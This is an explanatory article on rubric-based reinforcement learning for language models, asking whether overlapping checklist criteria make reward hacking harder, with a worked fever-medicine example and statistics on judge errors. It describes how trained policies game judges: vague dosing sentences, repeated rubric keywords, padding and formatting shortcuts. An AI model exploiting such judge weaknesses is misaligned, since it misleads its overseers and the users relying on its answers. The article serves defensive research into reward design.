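# Overlapping criteria as a defence against gaming checklist rewards

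## How does a checklist become a reward, and how is it gamed?

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks where no program can check the answer. For each prompt, a person or another language model writes a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, called a rubric or checklist. The model being trained, called the policy, answers the prompt, and a separate model, called the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met. The marks, weighted by importance, add up to a score, and training makes the policy more likely to produce answers with high scores.

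A policy can learn to earn more marks without giving better answers. One possible defence is to write overlapping criteria, so that the policy has to pass several checks of the same requirement. Whether this helps depends on how the marks are converted into a reward.

Reinforcement learning has improved language models most on tasks where answers can be checked easily and reliably, for example by comparing a maths answer with a key or running a program's tests. Medical advice, essays and conversations have no comparable check, so developers have relied on reward models. A reward model is a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to give any answer a single number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that these models need a great many comparisons and tend to reward surface features such as length and formatting. The number also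 comes without reasons. A rubric splits the verdict into small questions that a judge can answer one at a time and that a person can read afterwards.

Some developers now use this practice to train large production models. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional reward models with rubric-guided training data and a language model as judge for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy also serves as the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds signs of similar criteria in the training of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though developers often document this only in part.

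### One step of training

A parent types "My baby has a fever". The message comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training that deals mostly with medical questions. A simple rubric for it might hold four criteria of equal weight:

- The reply states early on when the baby needs emergency care (the emergency referral).
- The reply gives the correct dose of fever medicine.
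- The reply names the warning signs to watch for.
- The reply is clearly organised.

The policy first writes several different replies to this one prompt; Gunjal and colleagues had it write 16. The judge marks every reply against every criterion, 1 for met and 0 for not met. A reply's reward is the weighted share of the criteria it meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, each w is a weight and each c is a mark. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards for prompts with seven and twenty criteria are on the same scale.

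Training then compares the rewards of replies to the same prompt, usually with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve maths problems. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It applies the result to every token of the reply, making those tokens more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

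Suppose the policy wrote four replies to the parent and the judge marked them like this:

| Reply | Referral early | Dose correct | Warning signs | Organised | Reward | Relative to group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | no | no | yes | yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | no | no | no | yes | 0.25 | −1.41 |
| D | no | yes | yes | yes | 0.75 | +1.41 |

The average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. The update pushes the policy towards D and away from C, and has no effect on A or B. But D doesn't include an early statement of when the baby needs emergency care. A does, yet it gets the same score as B, which gets neither the referral nor the dose right. This can happen because a plain sum lets one criterion make up for another.

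The direction of the update depends only on differences in reward within the group. If all four replies had been well organised, that criterion would have added 0.25 to every reward and left the direction unchanged.

Rubrics can also list faults that an answer should avoid, and the formulas for scoring these differ slightly. Gunjal and colleagues phrase them positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so the formula above still works. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow negative weights and add the size of the weight to the reward when the fault is absent. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a fault subtracts points, but the reward cannot fall below zero.

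Each step changes the policy very slightly, but there are many steps. The runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight replies per prompt, or roughly 154,000 marked replies per run. A low-effort behaviour that earns a mark will probably appear somewhere in a sample that large, and an update that favours it makes it more common in the next batch.

### Two designs from 2025

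Checklists were mostly a tool for evaluating models until July 2025, when two papers used them to train models.

*Rubrics as Rewards* covers expert questions. Gunjal and colleagues had a stronger model write a rubric for each of about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science, using a reference answer. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria. Each criterion has a label, which the formula converts into a weight of 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

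"Rubrics as Rewards" tests two ways of turning a rubric into a number. The judge either marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the marks, or it sees the whole list, labels included, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Scoring the whole list did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, a policy trained this way beat one trained on the judge's rating without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. I would put more weight on the smaller figure because GPT-4o-mini both set the reward in training and scored the HealthBench answers, whereas a multiple-choice question has a known answer.

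With separate marks, anyone can see how much each criterion earned, and an extra criterion changes the reward by a known amount. A single rating removes the need to tune weights, but makes it impossible to trace how much weight each criterion received. Gunjal and colleagues leave the choice to practitioners, but warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". The weighted sum is still the most common choice, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Mahmoud and colleagues use an intermediate arrangement in their experiments, in which the judge reads all the criteria at once but returns a separate mark for each.

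*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) introduced reinforcement learning from checklist feedback. It uses 130,000 everyday instructions from real conversations with chatbots. Small models wrote answers of varying quality to each instruction. A larger model then listed the ways such answers could fail and turned the list into yes-or-no questions, each rated for importance from 0 to 100. For the instruction to make a sentence with "dense", the checklist's two questions are whether the text contains the word and whether the text is a coherent, grammatical sentence.

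The judge scored each item 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average became the item's score. Where a short program could check the item exactly, its result counted too. The policy wrote two answers per instruction, and the one with the higher weighted average of item scores became the preferred answer. The policy was then trained on these fixed pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than GRPO. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

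Checklist feedback was the only method compared that improved the policy on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, it raised the score from 78.1 to 84.1. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered the score to 76.1, which is good evidence that the gain came from the checklist and not just from the size of the judge.

### Two routes to gaming

Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the reward without improving the quality it stands for. In the first experiments with checklist feedback, policies sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. To prevent this, the researchers added a requirement to every checklist, at full weight, that the answer address the request directly and leave out off-topic material.

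In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a policy trained on a weighted sum answered the parent of a feverish baby with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One of them requires that the reply not bury the referral in verbose text. The policy had trained only on an ordinary rubric, not on the physicians' criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues, who measured gaming in medicine and science, distinguish two ways it can happen. In one, the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. They found that judges kept making the same few mistakes, which were crediting a two-part criterion when the answer covers only one part, inferring a claim that the answer never makes, and crediting an answer merely for being on the right topic. A reply to the parent might say "give paracetamol according to your baby's weight", and a careless judge would mark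 the dose as correct although the reply contains no dose. Instructions alone do not prevent this, since judges in these experiments still credited half-met criteria even though the grading prompt required every part to be met.

In the other, the judge marks every criterion correctly, but the rubric leaves out something that matters. A reply could meet all four fever criteria, then run on for several pages, recommend a needless test and make a false claim about cold baths, and still receive a reward of 1.0. Such gaps are common, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, because a rubric writer can list the facts that should appear in an answer but can hardly list every way an answer might be bloated, tangential, overconfident or subtly false.

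Errors by the judge and flaws in the criterion are not always easy to tell apart. Shan and Shao describe policies that repeat the rubric's keywords, with sentences like "I have ensured safety", and so satisfy the wording of a criterion but not its meaning. The fault could lie in the judge's overly literal reading or in the criterion's loose wording.

Either way, a weighted sum favours the easiest marks. The expected reward is the weighted average of the probabilities that the policy meets each criterion, so in the fever rubric, raising any one of them by ten percentage points adds 0.025. Headings and bullet points are easy to produce, while a correct dose takes medical knowledge that a small model may not reliably have. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes the same argument about a triage decision and a reminder to stay hydrated, and proposes grouping criteria and giving credit only when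 every criterion in a group is met. The argument is about what the reward favours and does not prove where training will end up.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that the judge applies the same criteria at every training step, and that many of them are generic lines, such as "uses clear language", that recur from prompt to prompt. Once the policy has found a shortcut (an easy behaviour that meets a criterion without the quality it is meant to measure), that shortcut can therefore increase the reward across a whole dataset.

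Rubrics already contain some repetition. A sample from *Rubrics as Rewards*, about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, has one criterion for applying the right formula and another for showing the steps of the same calculation. Someone worried about the baby's dose could deliberately replace the single dose criterion with three: the reply gives a figure, the figure suits the baby's weight, and the parent could measure it out. A vague reply would have to satisfy the judge on all three. But the same judge would score all three, and if each kept the weight of the original, the dose would make up half of the reward instead of a quarter. Would checking each requirement several times make the reward harder to game?

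## What counts as overlap, and how is it measured?

People use "redundancy" for at least four different ways of checking the baby's dose several times. Each starts from the same criterion, "The reply gives the correct dose of fever medicine".

| Arrangement | On the fever rubric | What the extra mark can add |
|---|---|---|
| Same text twice | The dose criterion appears on the list two times | More weight, and a second draw if the judge's marks vary from run to run |
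| Near-duplicate | A new criterion reads "The parent learns the right amount of medicine to give" | More weight, and a chance that the new wording avoids a misreading |
| Different evidence | A new criterion checks that the reply's dose per kilogram, multiplied by the baby's weight, gives the stated figure | A mark that can fail for a reason of its own |
| Several judges | Three judge models mark the single dose criterion | Another opinion on the same question |

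An added criterion tests something new only if it requires different evidence in the reply. For example, a policy that has learned to produce a plausible figure without any working would meet a criterion that requires a figure but fail one that also requires the working. Using several judges adds no criteria, but independent opinions are counted in the same way as independent criteria, so the literatures on the two also overlap.

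Deciding whether two criteria are near-duplicates or cover different evidence takes some judgement. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways rubrics fail, based on expert annotations of 85 rubrics. It calls criteria redundant when the same behaviour earns or loses marks more than once, and it offers two tests: whether the additional criterion gives a grader any new information, and whether removing it would change what the rubric evaluates or only how the points are distributed. Criteria can depend on each other and still pass these tests. "The output is valid JSON" and "the output has the required keys" are separate checks, even though broken JSON fails both. By the same rule, three criteria that check whether a reply gives a figure, whether the figure fits the baby's weight and whether it is easy to measure are not redundant, even though a reply with no figure fails all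 three.

### Should criteria correlate at all?

Social scientists distinguish two ways in which a list of items can relate to the thing it measures. In a reflective model, one underlying trait drives the scores on all the items. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* writes the model as

yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the score on item i, η is the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the score depends on the trait, and εᵢ is error. Because every item depends on the same trait, the items should correlate, and losing one does little harm.

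In a formative model the items make up the quantity instead. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, a 2026 review, gives the equation

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

where each x is an item, each γ is its contribution and ζ stands for everything the list leaves out. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, which sets standards for research on health questionnaires, uses stress as its example. A questionnaire might ask about job loss, a death in the family and divorce. These events need not happen together, and a researcher who deleted divorce because it correlated poorly with job loss would simply have a worse measure of stress.

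Formative items remain controversial because most measurement theory assumes that items depend on the trait. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) subtitled *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* "A Minority Report". But for rubrics, the distinction between formative and reflective items is hard to do without. The fever rubric as a whole is formative because its four criteria together make up a good reply, and a reply can easily meet one without the others. Several checks of the dose form a reflective group inside it. Dose and organisation needn't correlate, but if two dose checks hardly correlate, one of them probably isn't checking the dose.

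Mixing the two kinds of item in one sum causes double counting. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* in 2008 for people who build country rankings. It explains that if two indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ measure the same thing, that thing has a weight of w₁ + w₂ in the index, even if nobody intended it. It suggests choosing indicators that correlate weakly or lowering the weights of those that correlate strongly. In the fever rubric, giving each of two dose criteria half the original weight keeps their combined weight at a quarter.

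Correlation within a reflective group is still weak evidence that the group measures what it should. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that two scores can agree just because the same method produced them. They proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Scores for the same trait from different methods should agree, and should agree more closely than scores for different traits from the same method.

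Suppose a judge model and a pharmacist both score many replies on whether the dose is correct and how well the reply is organised. If the judge's dose scores correlate at 0.6 with its own organisation scores but only at 0.3 with the pharmacist's dose scores, they mostly reflect the judge's general impression of the reply. Giving the same judge ten more dose criteria would not reveal this, because all its scores for a reply come from one method. A short program that checks the dose against a table would be a second method.

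### How many checks is a set of checks worth?

For yes-or-no marks the usual measure of association is phi, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ones and zeros. Say a judge marks 100 replies on two dose criteria. Forty replies meet both, forty meet neither, and each criterion has ten replies that meet it alone. Then

φ = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.6

The numerator of phi compares the agreements with the disagreements, and the denominator adjusts for how many replies pass and fail each criterion. Phi is 0 when the marks on the two criteria are unrelated and 1 when they always match.

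Cronbach's alpha condenses the correlations in a whole list into one figure for internal consistency. Its version for yes-or-no items goes by the name KR-20. In standardised form,

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs. This is also the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliable a test becomes as it gets longer. Three criteria that correlate at 0.6 have an alpha of 0.82, and nine have 0.93. Length alone can produce a respectable value: at an average correlation of only 0.1, ten items reach 0.53 and thirty reach 0.77.

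The effective number answers a different question, which is how many independent checks would average out error as well as the set at hand. Averaging n independent checks, each with error variance σ², leaves a variance of σ²/n. If k checks have errors that correlate at φ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Nine checks count as nine independent checks when φ is 0 and as one when φ is 1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine judge models whose errors correlated at 0.39 on average and obtained an effective number of 2.2. At that correlation, the effective number stays below 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many checks are added. The formula is less accurate for a mixture of careful and sloppy checks. For raw errors, it gives an exact ratio of variances only when the error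 variances are equal, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out.

Alpha and the effective number are easy to confuse because they have the same denominator. However, alpha uses the correlation between marks, interpreted as a sign of a shared trait, while the effective number requires the correlation between errors.

The marks from the two dose criteria above can be correlated even when their mistakes are independent. Suppose half of the 100 replies contain the correct dose, and each criterion gives the right mark 89% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the other's. Their marks will correlate at 0.6 because both usually track the truth. With three such criteria, a majority vote would be wrong only about 3.5% of the time. If the criteria always made the same mistakes, the majority would be wrong 11% of the time, the same as a single criterion. Putting the 0.6 into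 the formula would give an effective number of 1.4 for the three independent criteria, when it should be 3.

Avoiding this requires knowing which answers are correct. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) computes the correlation between repeated judgements of the same item separately for correct and incorrect answers. With the two groups pooled, two models that reason by default seemed to repeat themselves far more than the others, but the difference vanished when the researchers separated the groups.

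In the ideal case, which test theorists call local independence, one mark gives no further information about another once the answer's true quality is known. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) builds a reward on a statistical model that assumes local independence, and tests how well the assumption holds on real rubrics. An estimate of each answer's overall quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the information that pairs of marks share. The remaining 15% to 27% could come from near-duplicate criteria, criteria on the same subtopic, or mistakes that the judge repeats. The figure doesn't separate these sources, which have very different implications for gaming.

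### Consistent marks can be wrong

High internal consistency can be a bad sign in a rubric, for a reason the psychologist Jane Loevinger described in 1954 and called the attenuation paradox. Making items correlate more strongly improves a test at first, but past some point it makes the total a worse guide to the trait. In the extreme case, ten equally difficult items correlate perfectly, and everyone scores either zero or ten, so the test cannot rank people who have the same score. Ten less correlated items of varying difficulty would produce many different totals. If the ten perfectly correlated items were used as a rubric in training, each reply in a group would also score zero or ten, and the update would treat all replies with the same score alike.

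Consistency can also rise because the list has become narrower. If the four fever criteria correlate at 0.1 on average, their alpha is 0.31. Replacing the criteria for referral, warning signs and organisation with three restatements of the dose criterion that correlate at 0.8 raises alpha to 0.94, but the reward no longer depends on whether the parent is told about the emergency room. For formative lists, the 2026 review of measurement models recommends checking content coverage and the effect of leaving out an item, and does not accept internal consistency as a test of validity.

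Even where consistency is the right thing to require, it is weak evidence about the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, constructed 210 short science answers so that the correct mark for every criterion was known in advance. Each answer contained a random subset of ten claims from a checklist. Most of the omitted claims were replaced with a distractor, a sentence on the same subtopic that asserts something else. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, judged the answers, and 180 of its outputs were complete enough to score.

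KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct marks, so a judge that got 4.7% of the marks wrong looked about as consistent as one that made no errors. KR-20 depended mostly on the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, Zhu raised it from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality.

The two values matched closely partly by coincidence. Random mistakes at the same rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's mistakes clustered within particular answers and questions, which pushed the coefficient back up. If a judge repeats an error across the criteria for one answer, the marks agree with each other, and that agreement raises the measured reliability.

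The errors were also almost all false accepts. The judge credited 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. In one answer about refrigerators, it credited a criterion about an expansion valve, though the answer mentioned only that expansion cools the refrigerant. False accepts are the errors that a policy can exploit for reward, and KR-20 does not detect them. A developer needs correct marks for at least a sample of answers, preferably broken down by criterion, because errors can be concentrated in a few criteria. Here, five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors.

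Zhu's data also include a rare direct measurement of how errors correlate between criteria when one judge marks them all. The average correlation was 0.063, which is a mild loss: ten checks are equivalent to roughly 6.4 independent ones. But each checklist consisted of ten different claims, and the correlation is probably higher between criteria that ask about the same claim. The answers also repeated the correct sentences word for word, which made the judge's task easier than it would be with a real rubric.

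### How much do real rubrics overlap?

Correlations between criteria can be high even when the people who write a rubric try to avoid overlap. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave 70 consulting tasks to three AI research agents. Former consultants scored each of the 210 reports from 0 to 3 on five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance and focus, execution precision, and format. A senior consultant had revised the list beforehand specifically to make the criteria mutually exclusive. The average correlation between criteria was still 0.60, ranging from 0.45 for data integrity and format to 0.74 for data integrity and execution precision. Asthana and colleagues conclude that the rubric probably measures two or three qualities rather than five.

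Some of this correlation must be real, since an agent that misreads a source file will get both its facts and its calculations wrong. Some could also come from the marking, because one expert gave all five scores for a report, and a good or bad impression on one criterion may have influenced the others. The benchmark includes a partial version of the test Campbell and Fiske wanted, because human experts also graded each report on about 15 yes-or-no checks specific to its task. The share of checks a report passed correlated at 0.80 with its average rubric score. The rubric scores therefore evidently reflect more than a general impression, although the two methods are not fully separate because human experts graded both parts.

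The criteria were not interchangeable either. Among the reports that passed at least 80% of the yes-or-no checks, 12 scored below 2 on exactly one criterion. Five of these scored low only on execution precision, and four only on data integrity. These two criteria had the highest correlation in the rubric, at 0.74, but removing either one would have meant missing weak reports that scored acceptably on the other.

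Outright redundancy is less common than correlation. Using their stricter definition, Qi and colleagues found redundant criteria in 26% of human-written rubrics and 23% of machine-generated ones. To test an automatic measure of redundancy, they took 60 rubrics written by human experts and had a language model paraphrase some of the criteria and insert each paraphrase next to the original. They computed the redundancy score by representing the text of each criterion as a vector and averaging the cosine similarity of all pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8. The score rose when they planted paraphrases and did not respond to any of the seven other faults they planted. But it stayed flat as the share of duplicated criteria grew from about a quarter to about three quarters, as one would expect, because adding more similar pairs hardly changes an average taken only over similar pairs. The score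 is therefore useful for flagging rubrics to inspect, but it doesn't measure how much of the reward comes from repeats.

Similar wording is only a proxy for whether two criteria's marks change together, which is what matters in training. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly on 105 HealthBench questions. A language model answered each question, then edited its answer as little as possible to flip the mark on one criterion, without seeing the others. A judge then marked the edited answer against the whole rubric. A second criterion counted as overlapping with the first if its mark also flipped in the same direction.

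In the expert-written rubrics, editing an answer to fail a criterion it had met made it fail at least one other 53% of the time. Editing an answer to meet a criterion it had failed made it meet another only 29% of the time. The first figure probably overstates how much the criteria have in common, because an edit that removes a dose, for example, may also remove a warning in the same sentence. Rubrics that language models wrote for the same questions showed the same asymmetry but less overlap.

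The 29% is the more relevant number for training, since a policy raises its reward by turning failed criteria into met ones. In about seven cases out of ten, an edit that earned one mark earned no others, so most of the remaining marks required separate work. However, these edits were genuine attempts to meet the criterion. A vague sentence about dosing that misleads the judge on one dose check could also mislead it on the other two, and the policy would then meet three criteria with no more effort than one.

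## When should an overlapping criterion make gaming harder?

Suppose the policy has found a shortcut for the fever rubric. It writes a tidy reply with headings, including "Warning signs" with a few vague lines under it. The judge marks the warning signs and organisation criteria as met, so the reply earns 2 of 4 marks without giving an emergency referral or a dose. Overlapping criteria can raise this shortcut's reward, lower it or leave it unchanged. The calculations below use invented probabilities to illustrate this.

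### A perfect copy only changes the weights

Start with copies that always receive the same mark as the original.

| Rubric | Marks the shortcut earns | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The four original criteria | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Every criterion three times | 6 of 12 | 0.50 |
| Only "organised" three times | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Only the emergency referral three times | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |

Copying every criterion does not change the reward, because the score is divided by the total weight. Copying a single criterion is the same as giving it a weight of three, which the developer could have done directly. A perfect copy therefore helps only if it adds weight to a requirement that the shortcut misses.

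Rubric writers don't necessarily repeat the requirements that matter most. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example about longer working hours, in which an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks scores lower than a less informative one because the weaker answer's recommendation meets three overlapping criteria. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) defends repetition. Its method has language models write criteria from several roles and removes only exact duplicates, arguing that a requirement may be important if several roles arrive at it independently. That is reasonable, but the roles could also converge on whatever is easiest to think of, such as a clear structure.

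Excess weight on one criterion can also harm requirements that nobody copied. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI system that divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. The pull on each quality that the reward covers is

pull = λr + (1 − λ)w

where r is its weight in the reward, w is its true importance to the designer, and λ is how far the reward, as opposed to the designer's real aims, drives behaviour. For qualities outside the reward, only (1 − λ)w remains. Wang and Huang conclude that a quality gets too much effort whenever r is larger than w. Strictly, that depends on the other weights too, since all the effort comes from one budget, and a slightly overweighted quality can lose effort to a heavily overweighted one. In the fever rubric, tripling "organised" could reduce the effort that goes into the dose, although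 the dose criterion itself is unchanged.

### Imperfect copies make a complete shortcut rarer

Overlap can do something that changing a criterion's weight cannot if the copies sometimes receive different marks. For example, a policy that doesn't know the right dose might try out vague sentences about medicine, each with a 0.3 chance of earning the mark on any one dose criterion. Suppose the dose criteria split the original criterion's weight between them, so that the total weight stays the same.

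The average sentence earns 30% of the dose marks whether there are one, three or nine dose criteria, so overlap doesn't lower the average score of a shortcut. It does lower the best score a search is likely to find, which matters because training repeats whatever scored well. About 30 of 100 sentences get full marks for the dose when there is one criterion. With nine criteria whose errors are independent, the best of 100 sentences typically earns about six marks out of nine.

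The next table gives the chance that at least one of the sentences tried earns every dose mark.

| Dose criteria | 1 sentence tried | 100 tried | 100,000 tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Three, with independent mistakes | 2.7% | 94% | almost 100% |
| Nine, with independent mistakes | 0.002% | 0.2% | 86% |
| Nine that always get the same mark | 30% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

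Each independent criterion multiplies the number of attempts needed by about 3.3. With nine such criteria, about one attempt in 51,000 produces a sentence that earns every mark.

A real run can involve that many attempts. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, with about 20,000 prompts in each of two subject areas, so a single pass through one area's prompts produces about 320,000 answers. Most won't contain a new shortcut, and a sentence that works for one prompt may fail on the next, so the effective search is smaller than 320,000 attempts. But it is also better directed than random guessing, because each update makes partly successful sentences more common and later answers include variations on them.

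The protection also depends on how often the policy gets the dose right. Suppose one reply in 100 gives the correct dose and earns every dose mark, and all other replies contain a vague sentence. With one dose criterion, full marks come from a vague sentence about 30 times as often as from a correct dose. With three independent criteria, the ratio falls to just under 3. With four, full marks come from a correct dose more often than from a vague sentence, and with nine, about 500 times as often. If the policy never gets the dose right, training has no correct dose to reinforce. It will then favour vague sentences that earn six marks over those that earn three, so the policy will learn to write vague sentences that earn more marks.

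Additive aggregation weakens this protection because it gives credit for partial success. A policy can collect the nine marks by putting several sentences in one reply, so it doesn't need a single sentence that earns them all. On average, it takes only eight or nine sentences to earn each mark at least once. A reply with all of these sentences would get full marks for the dose, provided that no sentence cancels a mark that another has earned. The reply would be long, so this strategy is most attractive when the rubric doesn't penalise length. Giving credit only when a reply passes every copy would remove the partial credit.

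Even a small correlation between the mistakes can undo much of the protection. Zhu measured an average correlation of 0.063 between one judge's errors on different claims. At that correlation, nine criteria would still be worth about six independent ones by the effective-number formula. But if the correlation arises because 6.3% of sentences get the same mark on all nine criteria, and the marks on the rest are independent, about one sentence in 53 would earn every mark. A search through 100 sentences would then have an 85% chance of finding one. If sentences instead differ gradually in how convincing they are, the same correlation gives about one in 2,000. Both rates are far higher than the one in 51,000 expected with independent criteria.

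The effective number describes how well averaging works on typical replies, but training moves the policy towards the unusual replies on which all the copies fail together. A low correlation measured before training is therefore only weak evidence that the overlap will protect against gaming.

### Copies don't add what the rubric leaves out

Better marking would remove the shortcuts described so far, which rely on the judge's mistakes, but it would not remove every form of gaming. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of a trained policy with those of the model it started from. Strong judges preferred the trained policy's answers when they used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original model's answers overall when they did not. Training with a stronger judge reduced the preference for the original model's answers but did not eliminate it.

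*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about incomplete rewards. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a machine a reward that depends on only J < L of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The machine increases the reward as far as it can.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every unlisted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, and increase the reward.

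The second theorem gives the conditions under which this must be harmful. Pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must eventually lead to a state that is impossible or bad for the person. This is typically the case when each attribute, as it grows, brings less and less benefit compared with what it takes to increase it. At least one unlisted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete reward eventually lowers the person's welfare below any given level, whatever method the machine uses.

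Both theorems cover every continuous reward that increases with each listed attribute. Counting one attribute three times gives another such reward over the same J attributes, so both theorems still apply when criteria are copied.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate it with a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the value of a state is the sum of the four. The resource limit is that their squares can add up to at most 100. Whichever two attributes the reward includes, total value ends up below its starting level. In the run they plot in detail, it rises at first and then falls. The end points are easy to calculate if no attribute can fall below zero:

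| What the reward counts | Total value when fully optimised |
|---|---|
| All four attributes | 20.0 |
| Three attributes | 17.3 |
| Two attributes | 14.1 |
| Two attributes, each three times | 14.1 |
| Two attributes, one of them three times | 12.6 |

Adding a missing attribute recovers about half the loss, while copying a listed one does nothing at best.

Some of the assumptions fit rubrics better than others. Resources are roughly limited, because a reply has a maximum length and a parent with a sick baby has limited attention. But a reply can only get so bad, so value cannot fall without limit, and no training run optimises completely. A yes-or-no criterion also gives no further reward once a reply meets it. If a short, accurate reply and a bloated one both score 1.0, the reward doesn't push the policy towards the bloated one. The reward does encourage padding if it makes a reply more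 likely to meet some criterion. Extra copies of a criterion could make this worse, since the policy may gain by saying more about the dose as long as one of nine dose criteria remains unmet.

Some qualities may improve even if the checklist doesn't list them. Wang and Huang note that effort on one quality can benefit another, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. This reduces the neglect of unlisted qualities but does not end it unless they rise and fall exactly with the listed ones.

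Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The machine could keep the unlisted attributes constant, or the person could revise the reward at regular intervals to cover whatever matters most at that point. Neither remedy involves measuring the listed attributes more thoroughly. For a rubric, the second would mean reading the policy's answers during training and adding criteria for whatever has deteriorated.

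### Random errors and errors that training seeks out

Averaging judges' scores works well against random errors but poorly against biases the judges share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates what happens when a panel of judges scores 20 equally good models and the highest average wins, so that the winner's whole lead is error. With one judge, the winner's score is 2.09 log-odds too high. Ten judges with unrelated preferences reduce this error to 0.66. If their preferences correlate at 0.9, ten judges reduce it only to 1.07, and no number of such judges can bring it below 0.89. Averaging twelve judges this similar cuts random variation to 29% of one judge's but removes shared bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, so the scores look much steadier but are almost as biased as before.

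Selection produces the same kind of error when AI systems improve themselves by testing several changes and keeping the best. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the winning change looks better than it is by an average of

overstatement = (1 − h²)σκ

if the test data are fresh. Here h² is the share of the variance in measured gains that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, and κ grows with the number of changes tested. If half the variance comes from noise, averaging four independent checks instead of using one reduces the overstatement by about two thirds.

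However, training changes which replies the policy writes, rather than only selecting from a fixed set, and so changes which mistakes the judge can make. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens, and overlap works better against some of them than others.

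| Kind | What goes wrong | On the fever rubric | What overlap can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score is partly luck | A reply comes first in its group because the judge misread it in its favour | Reduces the luck if the copies make independent mistakes |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | Naming more warning signs helps the parent, but a list of sixty does not | Helps if the copies stop working at different points |
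| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal | Careful replies often have headings, and the policy adds headings without the care | Helps if a copy checks for the care itself |
| Adversarial | An agent acts on the measure for its own ends | The policy learns phrases that earn the dose mark without giving a dose | Makes such phrases harder to find if the copies can fail separately |

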